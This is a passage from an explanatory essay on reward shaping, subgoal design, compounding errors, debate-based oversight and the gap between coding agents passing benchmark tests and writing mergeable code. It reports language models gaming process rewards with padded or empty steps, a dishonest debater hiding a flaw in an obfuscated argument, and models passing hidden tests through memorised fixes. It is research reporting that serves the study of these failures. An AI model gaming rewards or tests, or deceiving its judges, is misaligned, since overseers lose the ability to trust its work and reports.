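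*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that every final state must have a potential of zero when runs have a finite length. Otherwise, an agent with a time limit is rewarded for where it stops, and might prefer to wait near the goal rather than risk a difficult last step.

Φ itself doesn't have to be accurate. A bad potential may slow learning down, but the best policy stays the best. A good potential speeds learning up, and Klassen points out that the ideal choice is V* itself. Subgoals can also go into the potential. In one of the tasks in the slides, an agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, and the potential is

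Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed. If t is 50, each flag raises the potential by 10. The agent can't collect the same flag twice, because the state records which flags it already has.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that an ordinary milestone bonus that the agent can earn only once doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which route is best. For example, a bonus of 3 for reaching a checkpoint makes a detour of two extra moves worthwhile. With potential-based shaping, the agent would have to give the 3 back by the end.

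Ng and colleagues also show that their condition is necessary when nothing more is known about the task. Apart from rescaling the rewards, any other kind of change can then lead to a worse policy. Other bonuses may be harmless, but nobody can know that without looking at the task. The theorem also applies only to the original reward, so if that reward is a poor proxy, the shaped reward will be too.

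### Rewards for each reasoning step

Language models usually solve mathematical problems by writing out a series of steps. Developers can reward only the final answer, or they can use a process reward model, which scores each step. If they add up the scores, a useless step raises the total without any penalty, much as the bicycle was not penalized for the half of its circle that led away from the goal.

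This fault appears in language models. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 24.90% of the problems in MATH, a standard benchmark, before this training. Rewarding only correct answers raised that to 30.58%, but when step scores were added, it fell to 11.16% after one pass through the training data. The model trained with step scores wrote more and more short steps, and eventually single words and emoji. In one example, steps like "Understand pattern" and "Solve" each scored above 0.9, although they did nothing to solve the problem.

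Gao, Xu and colleagues then rewarded the model with the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. The scores in the middle cancel, so extra steps add nothing to the total reward. This differs slightly from the bonus in the theorem because the total still depends on the score of the first step, but that score adds at most 1 point, while a correct answer adds 5. Accuracy recovered to 30.68%, which was hardly better than rewarding correct answers alone. Adding a cap on high scores raised it to 31.44%.

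More recent experiments show the same fault. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on summed step scores, and training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. It had learned to write high-scoring opening thoughts without going on to solve the problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that critiques answers. The model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

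Models can also exploit step rewards by writing too little. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports both padded answers and answers with extremely few steps. Cheng and colleagues ran into overly short answers after they fixed padding. To prevent padding, they scored each answer by its lowest step reward instead of the sum, because adding steps can't raise the minimum. Training became much more stable, and the average score reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when only correct answers were rewarded.

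But leaving steps out can't lower the minimum step reward either. Around training step 270, the model began to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. The reward model scored these replies highly because it processes text from left to right and couldn't detect that no solution would follow. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. In another run, with the step rewards doubled, training still collapsed after the checker accepted some long, repetitive answers as correct.

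In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) build step rewards from a potential. Their reward model estimates h, the probability that a step is the first to go wrong, and the step's reward is log(1 − h). This is never above zero, and the rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. For three steps that are each 90% likely to be right, that probability is 0.9³, or 0.729. A fourth step that is 99% likely to be right lowers it to 0.722, whereas adding the step probabilities would raise the score from 2.7 to 3.69.

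When Zhang and colleagues used ordinary step scores, rewards rose while answers became more repetitive and less accurate. Their own method stayed stable. It solved 77.8% of a 500-problem version of MATH, compared with 71.6% for ordinary step scores. On a harder competition set of only 30 problems, it solved 13 (43.3%), compared with 3 (10.0%).

However, in these runs nobody checked the final answers, so there was no original reward for the theorem to protect. The model could only maximise the reward model's estimate. The potential removes any gain from padding, but a model can still gain by making a wrong answer look right.

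Rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success also has a practical drawback. Many necessary steps don't change that chance until later steps build on them. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) finds that the change is zero for most steps, which leaves the model with as little guidance as before. Its solution is to look a few steps ahead for a change and give the earlier step some of the credit.

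Most recent work uses the theorem as a guide without relying on its guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which trains models to write computer-checked proofs, treats a potential based on the true value function as an ideal, because nobody has that function. *TACO* (2026) rewards each tool use according to how much closer it brings the model to a correct answer. It makes no end-to-end guarantee either, partly because its training method rescales rewards across groups of answers.

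Papers also disagree somewhat about potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* treats this as safe, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy learn at the same time. Both can be right, because the bonuses still cancel if the agent loses exactly as much when it leaves a state as it gained when it entered, but not if the developers have rescored the state in between.

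### Parts that don't depend on one another

Splitting a task is also safe if its parts are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and then reach a goal. The near door is 3 steps away, and the goal is 10 steps beyond it. The far door is 5 steps away, and the goal is 2 steps beyond it. If the subgoal is to leave the room in as few steps as possible, the robot takes the near door. Even if it does both parts of the trip perfectly, it needs 13 steps in total, while going through the far door would have taken 7.

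Dietterich, who uses a similar maze, calls the 13-step solution recursively optimal, meaning each subtask is done as well as possible given how the smaller subtasks inside it are done. The 7-step solution is hierarchically optimal, meaning it has the best total of all the plans the division into subtasks allows. It may still not be the best possible plan, because the division can rule some plans out. In the taxi example, the taxi can't pick up a passenger during a driving subtask.

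The near door would be the right choice if it were at most two steps further from the goal than the far door. So complete independence isn't necessary, as long as what happens later can't outweigh the local difference. Ties are also a problem. If both doors were 3 steps away, they would score equally on the local test, even though one leads to a 13-step trip and the other to a 5-step trip.

Including the remaining distance in the test fixes this. If leaving by the near door adds 10 steps and leaving by the far door adds 2, the totals are 13 and 7, and the robot correctly chooses the far door. These added steps are again a value function, but the robot needs it only at the doors. Dietterich describes an earlier algorithm that starts with guesses for these values, solves the task, updates the guesses and repeats. It eventually reaches the hierarchically optimal solution, but it may be no faster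 than solving the undivided problem. In practice, Dietterich leaves the values to the programmer.

An advantage of recursive optimality is that the robot can learn just once how to leave a room and reuse the skill everywhere. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a compromise in which the designer gives a subtask only the outside information that matters to it, such as the destination. The robot can then choose the exit that minimises the whole journey, though it has more cases to learn.

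A carelessly defined subtask can keep a robot from ever reaching its goal, not just make its route inefficient. Dietterich imagines that the subtask for the second room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room, which sounds natural because it resembles the subtask for the first room. But from most places in the second room, the nearest way to finish is to go back through a door. The robot then moves between the rooms forever, completing one subtask after another.

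### Prices for shared resources

Parts of a plan often depend on one another because they draw on the same budget. Suppose two teams share 10 units of machine time. The first team produces 8√x from x units, and the second produces 6√y from y units. If the first team cares only about its own output, it takes all 10 units and produces 25.3. Total output is highest when the first team gets 6.4 units and the second gets 3.6, which gives 20.2 + 11.4 = 31.6. Taking all the machine time therefore raises the first team's output from 20.2 to 25.3 but lowers the total by a fifth.

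At the best split, a little extra machine time is worth the same to both teams. The first team's output grows at a rate of 4/√x and the second's at 3/√y, and both are then about 1.58. Economists call this the shadow price. If each team has to pay 1.58 per unit, the first wants to maximise

8√x − 1.58x

and asks for 6.4 units. The second asks for 3.6. Neither team needs to know anything about the other.

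Someone still has to find the right price. At a price of 1, the teams ask for 16 and 9 units, far more than the 10 available. At a price of 2, they ask for 4 and 2.25, which leaves 3.75 units unused. A manager can adjust the price until the requests add up to 10. An approximate answer is good enough here, since even an equal split produces 31.3.

This works because each extra unit adds less than the one before. If each team's output were instead the square of the units it received, both teams would want all 10 units at any price below 10 and none at any price above 10, so no price would determine how to divide the units between them.

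*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) is a blog post about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One commenter on the post suggests that a single, very capable AI could coordinate its robots by setting internal prices for iron ore, robot-hours and everything else, including side effects. The AI could add a new price whenever it noticed something it had missed.

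Another commenter argues that prices can support an optimal allocation if people prefer more to less and nobody's demand depends on what others have. The argument also needs diminishing returns, as the example with squares shows. Demand for a fashionable handbag breaks the second condition. Rich buyers lose interest once others carry the bag, the others then lose interest too, the bag becomes exclusive again, and the price never settles. A third participant doubts that every side effect is worth pricing, because damage to the AI's reputation among people who react in complicated ways may be so hard to price that it's easier to be cautious.

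### Whether subgoals protect the parent goal by themselves

Alignment researchers disagree about how much of this protection a subgoal contains to begin with. In a post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue that subgoals have to "point back" to the main goal. In their example, a system that builds houses needs a part that aims to build stairs that suit the house, not just any stairs, but that part shouldn't be a second complete house-builder.

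Demski and Garrabrant consider this hard because a subsystem is useful only if its problem is smaller than the whole problem. If it can't pursue the whole goal, it needs a simpler instruction, and they don't know how to ask it to do a task rather than convince the rest of the system that it's doing the task. They think the problem may be manageable for parts that people design completely and for subgoals that an AI sets explicitly. They worry more about parts that a system finds through trial and error, because those parts may learn goals that differ from the training goal.

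Wentworth and Lorell are more optimistic. They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake, and who has no cocoa powder. The baker doesn't care if the oven melts after the cake is done, but if it melts while the baker is out buying cocoa powder, there will be no cake. Getting cocoa powder therefore comes with unstated constraints, such as not breaking the eggs on the way out.

In a restaurant the constraints are broader. A chef who cares about the restaurant's success doesn't know what the next customers will order, so they have reason not to waste ingredients that other dishes might need. Other chefs are working too, so the eggs should go back where everyone can find them. Almost every dish needs clean plates and counter space, so a chef baking a cake for the restaurant's sake has reason to leave some available, while a chef whose only goal was the cake might take them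 all.

Wentworth and Lorell then go much further and suggest that if the same constraints appear in subgoals of many different goals, an AI may not need a final goal at all. It could respect those constraints everywhere, which would make it predictable, open about its actions and unlikely to get in people's way. They connect this with corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down.

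One commenter objects that the chefs cooperate because they share a goal, and that this has little to do with the goal being instrumental. The commenter expects an AI without a final goal to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, with no reason to respect anyone who wants something else. One author replies that the constraints belong to the subgoals, not to the agents pursuing them. The AI would build batteries and robots only where this didn't interfere with a wide range of other goals, and would leave them available for others to use.

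The reply persuades the commenter that the idea is worth pursuing, but not that it works. Strict constraints tend to leave loopholes or paralyse the agent, and the commenter would rather have an AI that asks someone when it's unsure. The author answers that the constraints don't have to be strict and could work more like property rights, with the same rights emerging for many different goals.

Other objections concern what the constraints leave out. A rule against obstructing other subgoals could prevent a head chef from closing the restaurant for renovation, which stops the other chefs from cooking for a while but helps the restaurant in the end. The constraints may also protect only those whose goals already count. One commenter points out that a chef's good habits do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Another thinks the argument fails in war and law enforcement, where obstructing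 the other side's goals is often the point.

The argument about the cake is convincing for someone who has the cake in mind. The baker protects the oven because they know what the cocoa powder is for. A courier told only to fetch the powder as fast as possible has no such reason to protect the oven, and neither does the robot that heads for the nearest door. Wentworth and Lorell describe what a good subgoal should contain, while Demski and Garrabrant explain why it's hard to pass all of that on. These views are compatible as long as a parent goal exists.

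Removing the parent goal is much more speculative. It depends on whether very different goals produce the same constraints, and on whether those constraints protect people. Wentworth and Lorell suggest testing the idea by training a system to work with many copies of itself on shared tasks, but they report no results. One commenter adds that the constraints would bind an AI only while others could still affect its plans, so they would fail once it had a decisive advantage over them.

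## How small errors grow over many steps

Suppose every step of a task has passed a local test, and the test is right 99% of the time. A 100-step task then has about a 37% chance of containing no mistakes (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and a 500-step task has less than a 1% chance. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody can repair them.

The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task that succeeds with probability s has

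T = log s / log p

steps. With a 50% chance of success, a step accuracy of 99% allows 69 steps, and 99.9% allows 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this formula to show that gains that look tiny on a short test can greatly extend the tasks a language model can finish. It also finds that the formula's assumptions don't quite hold, since step accuracy changes during long tasks and models may correct their own mistakes.

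Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar model to AI agents. If the risk of failure is constant, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per step and the other half a constant 1%. The average risk falls from 5.5% to about 2.2% after 20 steps, because most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed.

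### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

One mistake can also make the next more likely. This is a familiar problem in imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, developers record the expert and train the system to predict what the expert did in each situation. Recordings of a good driver mostly show the car in the middle of the lane. If a car trained on them drifts towards the edge, it steers worse because the recordings hardly cover that situation, and it may drift further. A test on more recordings of the good driver wouldn't reveal this.

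Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Let ε be the probability of a wrong action at each step, measured in the situations the expert gets into, and let T be the number of steps. If each bad step costs at most 1, the total cost can be on the order of εT². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is

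ε(1 − ε)^(t−1)

and a learner that is lost from then on loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the average loss is about 4.9 steps out of 100, or 18.8 out of 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If each mistake cost only the step on which it happened, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Correction along the way can bring the total error down to about εT. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and an expert then says what they would have done in the situations the learner reached. The answers go into the training data, and the process repeats. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

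The improvement also depends on the task. The total loss is now on the order of μεT, where ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations and μ is the most loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. μ is small if the car can steer back into its lane, but it can be as large as T if the car has gone over a cliff, which makes the total loss quadratic in T again.

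For years these results suggested that learning from recordings alone was bound to go badly on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap arose because the older analysis scored the learner by counting wrong actions. They instead used the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Developers train language models to predict text with the same loss. The sum of these penalties over a recording measures how well the learner predicts the whole run.

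Foster and colleagues then bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. Both take the same path until the first departure, so this chance is the same whether it is measured on the learner's runs or the expert's. It shrinks as the number of recordings grows, and under their conditions it doesn't depend on T, the length of the run, so the total loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's loss relative to the expert didn't grow with the length of the task.

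The older bound still holds for anyone who knows only the error rate per step. The new bound requires a learner that can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and uses largely the same parameters at every step. It also requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can still grow with T².

Later papers examine what happens when these conditions fail:

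- **The learner is too simple to match the expert.** Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that any method that adds up a separate score for each step can then multiply the unavoidable error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to T. A different method avoids this in principle, but it takes an impractical amount of computation. In experiments on simulated robots, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that behaviour cloning got much worse on longer tasks and DAgger less so, and suspects the same cause.
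- **The expert makes mistakes.** If 5% of the expert's actions are noise, only about 0.6% of 100-step recordings are free of it. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, prove that the number of recordings needed to match the expert without the noise can grow exponentially with T. If the learner can ask the same noisy expert about the situations it reaches, a number that grows with T² is enough.

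In robots, small errors in a movement can build on one another. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a small training error can grow as fast as 2^T in the worst case, and that choosing several actions at once reduces the growth. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors played a significant role only with the smallest training set, of 100 demonstrations, and were a secondary factor with more data.

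### Acting on a slightly wrong estimate

An agent with a perfect value function can safely look only one step ahead, but in practice it has to use an estimate. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, show how much this can cost. Here ε is an amount of value rather than a probability, and the estimate is wrong by at most ε in every state. An agent that always takes the action that looks best by this estimate loses at most

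2γε / (1 − γ)

compared with the best possible policy. The discount factor γ is again the number by which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward.

The 2 comes from comparing two options. The estimate may be ε too low for the state that the best action leads to and ε too high for the state that a worse action leads to. Both states are one step away, so a single choice can cost up to 2γε. The agent can make the same mistake at every step, for a total of

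2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …)

and the sum in brackets is 1/(1 − γ). The loss can therefore reach 18ε when γ is 0.9, and 198ε when γ is 0.99.

A small example reaches this limit. A driver can park for free or circle the block at a cost of 1.98 per round. Being parked and being on the road are both worth 0, because a driver on the road can still park for free. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the driver estimates the value of being parked as −1 and of being on the road as +1, so ε is 1. Parking then looks worth 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99, and another round looks worth −1.98 + 0.99 × 1 = −0.99. A driver who always breaks this tie by circling never parks and loses 198. *Upper bounds on policy loss*, a chapter of online notes, calls the bound probably loose. It may be loose for most ordinary tasks, but nobody can tighten it for all tasks.

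Nobody can measure ε directly without knowing the perfect value function, but an agent can check whether its estimate for each state agrees with the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, using the best action. If the two never differ by more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, the formula then gives a bound of 19,800δ on the overall loss. Tighter bounds exist, but a small disagreement in the local check can still accompany a much larger overall loss.

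A smaller γ shrinks the bound, but partly because distant rewards then hardly count. When γ is 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives 100 steps from now is worth less than 0.003 today. An agent that never reaches it loses almost nothing by this measure, even if reaching it was the goal of the task. Singh and Yee warn about this themselves.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A long argument can also fail because of one bad step, which someone may have put there on purpose. This matters for debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One AI system breaks its answer into smaller claims, another disputes one of them, and they continue until a human judge can settle the disputed claim. The judge checks only one path through a possibly huge argument, so the honest debater has to be able to find the false claim.

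For *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A fast test shows that it has prime factors without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that no factor is smaller than some number X and that none is larger. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't tell which without making real progress towards factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, who could see that factoring is much harder than following a proof that the test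 works. But they were able to build less obvious examples for all the physics questions they were studying.

To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claim both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false: the first if A is false, or the second if A is true. The debater doesn't need to know which, and can then split each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random will miss it about 90% of the time.

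The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because an honest argument may be just as long and also depend on every step. In the honest arguments about physics, judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect. They conclude that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

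One reader suggested debating whether an argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, which is hard to prove to a judge. Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument first, which works only when the argument is short enough to write out.

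*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules for debate. A prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and bets that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. The prover gains only if it bets in the right direction, and gains more when the estimator's error is larger. A human judges the last round.

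Suppose the prover has hidden one false claim among ten and doesn't know which it is. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01, so the prover has little to gain and the estimator can win without ever finding the flaw.

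Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can avoid losing on average to a dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover. For an honest prover to win as well, it must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the argument must be stable. The number ρ measures stability. If each smaller claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong.

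Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of the supporting studies must be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all 100 of its claims to be true has a ρ of 100. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion is certain to be wrong.

The theorem guarantees an honest prover a payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1) after d levels of splitting, which is only 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and d is 5. Its bound on the estimator's work also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. With ten claims, that factor is already about a billion, so each split must contain few claims.

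When every workable way of splitting a true claim is unstable, the rules reject the argument. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but prover-estimator debate therefore doesn't solve the problem of long, fragile arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and fixed the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since proposed another protocol, with worst-case guarantees based on a stricter standard that requires honesty to be a debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does.

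### A million steps without a mistake

Despite these results, very long tasks can be completed without error, even with a small language model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on GPT-4.1 mini that made more than a million correct moves in a row. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

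The system gives every move to a fresh copy of the model and asks several copies for the same move. It accepts an answer once that answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each copy is right with probability p and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the accepted move is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The copies made an error about once in a thousand moves, so using one copy per move would have had almost no chance of finishing the puzzle. With k = 3, the formula gives an error about once in a billion moves and a 99.9% chance of finishing. A puzzle of a billion moves would need only k = 4.

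The votes help only if different copies make different mistakes. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But during the full task, a few moves were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that long or badly formatted answers were more likely to be wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (short pieces of text) were wrong roughly 10% of the time. The system discarded such answers instead of repairing them, which reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

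*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) also credits the result to splitting the task into single steps and cross-checking each one. But several features of this particular task made local checking enough:

- The prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle. Each step had one right move, and making all the right moves was certain to reach the goal, so the link between subgoal and parent goal couldn't break.
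- The positions of the disks and the previous move were all that a copy needed to know. Nothing from earlier in the task could matter later without showing up there.
- The right move was far more likely than any wrong one, and this stayed true as the number of disks grew.
- Two answers either matched exactly or didn't, so counting votes was easy.

Without the third feature, voting makes a right move less likely. If each copy is right 40% of the time and the wrong copies all give the same answer, voting with k = 3 lowers the chance of a right move to 23%. The first feature is perhaps the hardest to find elsewhere. If the plan is bad, voting correctly on how to carry it out does not fix it.

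Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not insight, the ability to come up with the strategy. In early experiments they also had the copies vote on how to split a problem, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They say the central question for the method is whether important problems outside mathematics can be split into steps this small and this easy to check.

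## AI agents that pass the checks and miss the purpose

Programming is well suited to being split into small, checkable steps because programmers already test code changes automatically. AI agents now write a lot of code, and several organisations have compared the code that passes such tests with the code people would actually use.

Most of these comparisons involve open-source projects, which publish their code and accept proposed changes, or patches, from outsiders. A project's maintainers, the people who run it, decide which patches to merge into the code. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard benchmark for AI agents, contains 500 problems from 12 such projects. For each one, the agent gets a description of the problem and a copy of the code from before a person fixed it. Hidden tests then check whether the agent's patch solves the problem without breaking anything else.

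The parent goal here is a better project, the subgoal is a patch that works, and the hidden tests are the local test. If the tests are weak, a patch can pass without working. An agent can also game them, for example by looking up the human solution. Or it can work honestly toward the wrong subgoal, such as by writing code that works today but that nobody else can maintain.

### Patches that maintainers wouldn't merge

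METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small early comparison. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 problems from two large projects to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per problem. The agent's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 patches by hand, each for a different problem, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

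Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four got the core function wrong, an error the tests should have caught. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring these patches up to standard, about a third of the time the original work took.

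The agent mostly did honest work on a subgoal, working code, that was only part of what the projects needed. Gaming doesn't explain these results, because the agent couldn't see the tests and METR threw out the runs in which it had found the human solution online. Both projects are large and have strict standards, though, and a small program used only by its author may not need much documentation.

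The reviewers in that comparison weren't the projects' maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

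METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. It therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

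The maintainers' strictness about small matters doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. METR also scored the patches by a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half what the automated tests suggested.

Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't solve the problem, so the tests were too weak. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, faults the tests were never meant to catch. The setup partly favoured the agents, since METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems and doesn't present the gap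 as a limit on what the models can do.

The models improved from one generation to the next, though not always in the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Maintainers would merge almost the same share of patches from Claude Opus 4 as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus 4's failures were only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality.

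It is less clear whether the gap between the test scores and the maintainers' scores is growing, which it must be to count as proxy drift. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend. The gap narrowed in one of the three projects.

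The gap may help explain another METR finding, from early 2025, that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Code that passes the tests saves less time if someone then has to spend half an hour cleaning it up.

### Tests that reject correct work

Automated tests also sometimes reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the problems.

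The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that enforced details the task didn't require. One set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one human patch fixed three separate problems in a mathematics library. The agent is told about only one but fails unless it fixes all three.

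The 59.4% covers only problems that OpenAI picked because a strong model often failed them. Bad tests are one cause of such failures, so the rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed. METR had maintainers review patches that failed the tests for 27 problems, and for only one problem did they find a patch worth merging.

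These figures measure different things, so METR's one in 27 is compatible with a much larger share of bad tests. A test can be too strict even if it rejected no good patches in a small sample, and a patch that a test wrongly rejects may still be too untidy to merge.

Such flaws matter more as models get better. When models failed most problems, a few dozen bad tests made little difference to the ranking. But if all 82 flawed problems were impossible to solve honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. In that case, flawed tests could account for most of those models' remaining failures.

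Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 had seen Django's release notes in training, and in its written reasoning it recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

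OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the description, for at least some problems. The models broke no rule, but their scores partly reflected their memory of material they had already seen. Overly strict tests make this worse, because a model that has seen the answer passes tests that a good programmer without it would fail.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but that recommendation didn't last. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found faults in 27.4% of them, and a group of engineers found faults in 34.1%.

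Some of SWE-Bench Pro's tests are too strict and others are too weak. The engineers thought the most serious fault in 9.4% of the problems was a test that let incomplete fixes through, while the AI agents put this at 4.1%. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model can score at most 70% from the sound ones, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

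### Tests written by maintainers

Another approach is to ask maintainers what would make them reject a patch and build the test from that. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. A patch that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. If it passes them all, its score also depends on less essential qualities such as readability.

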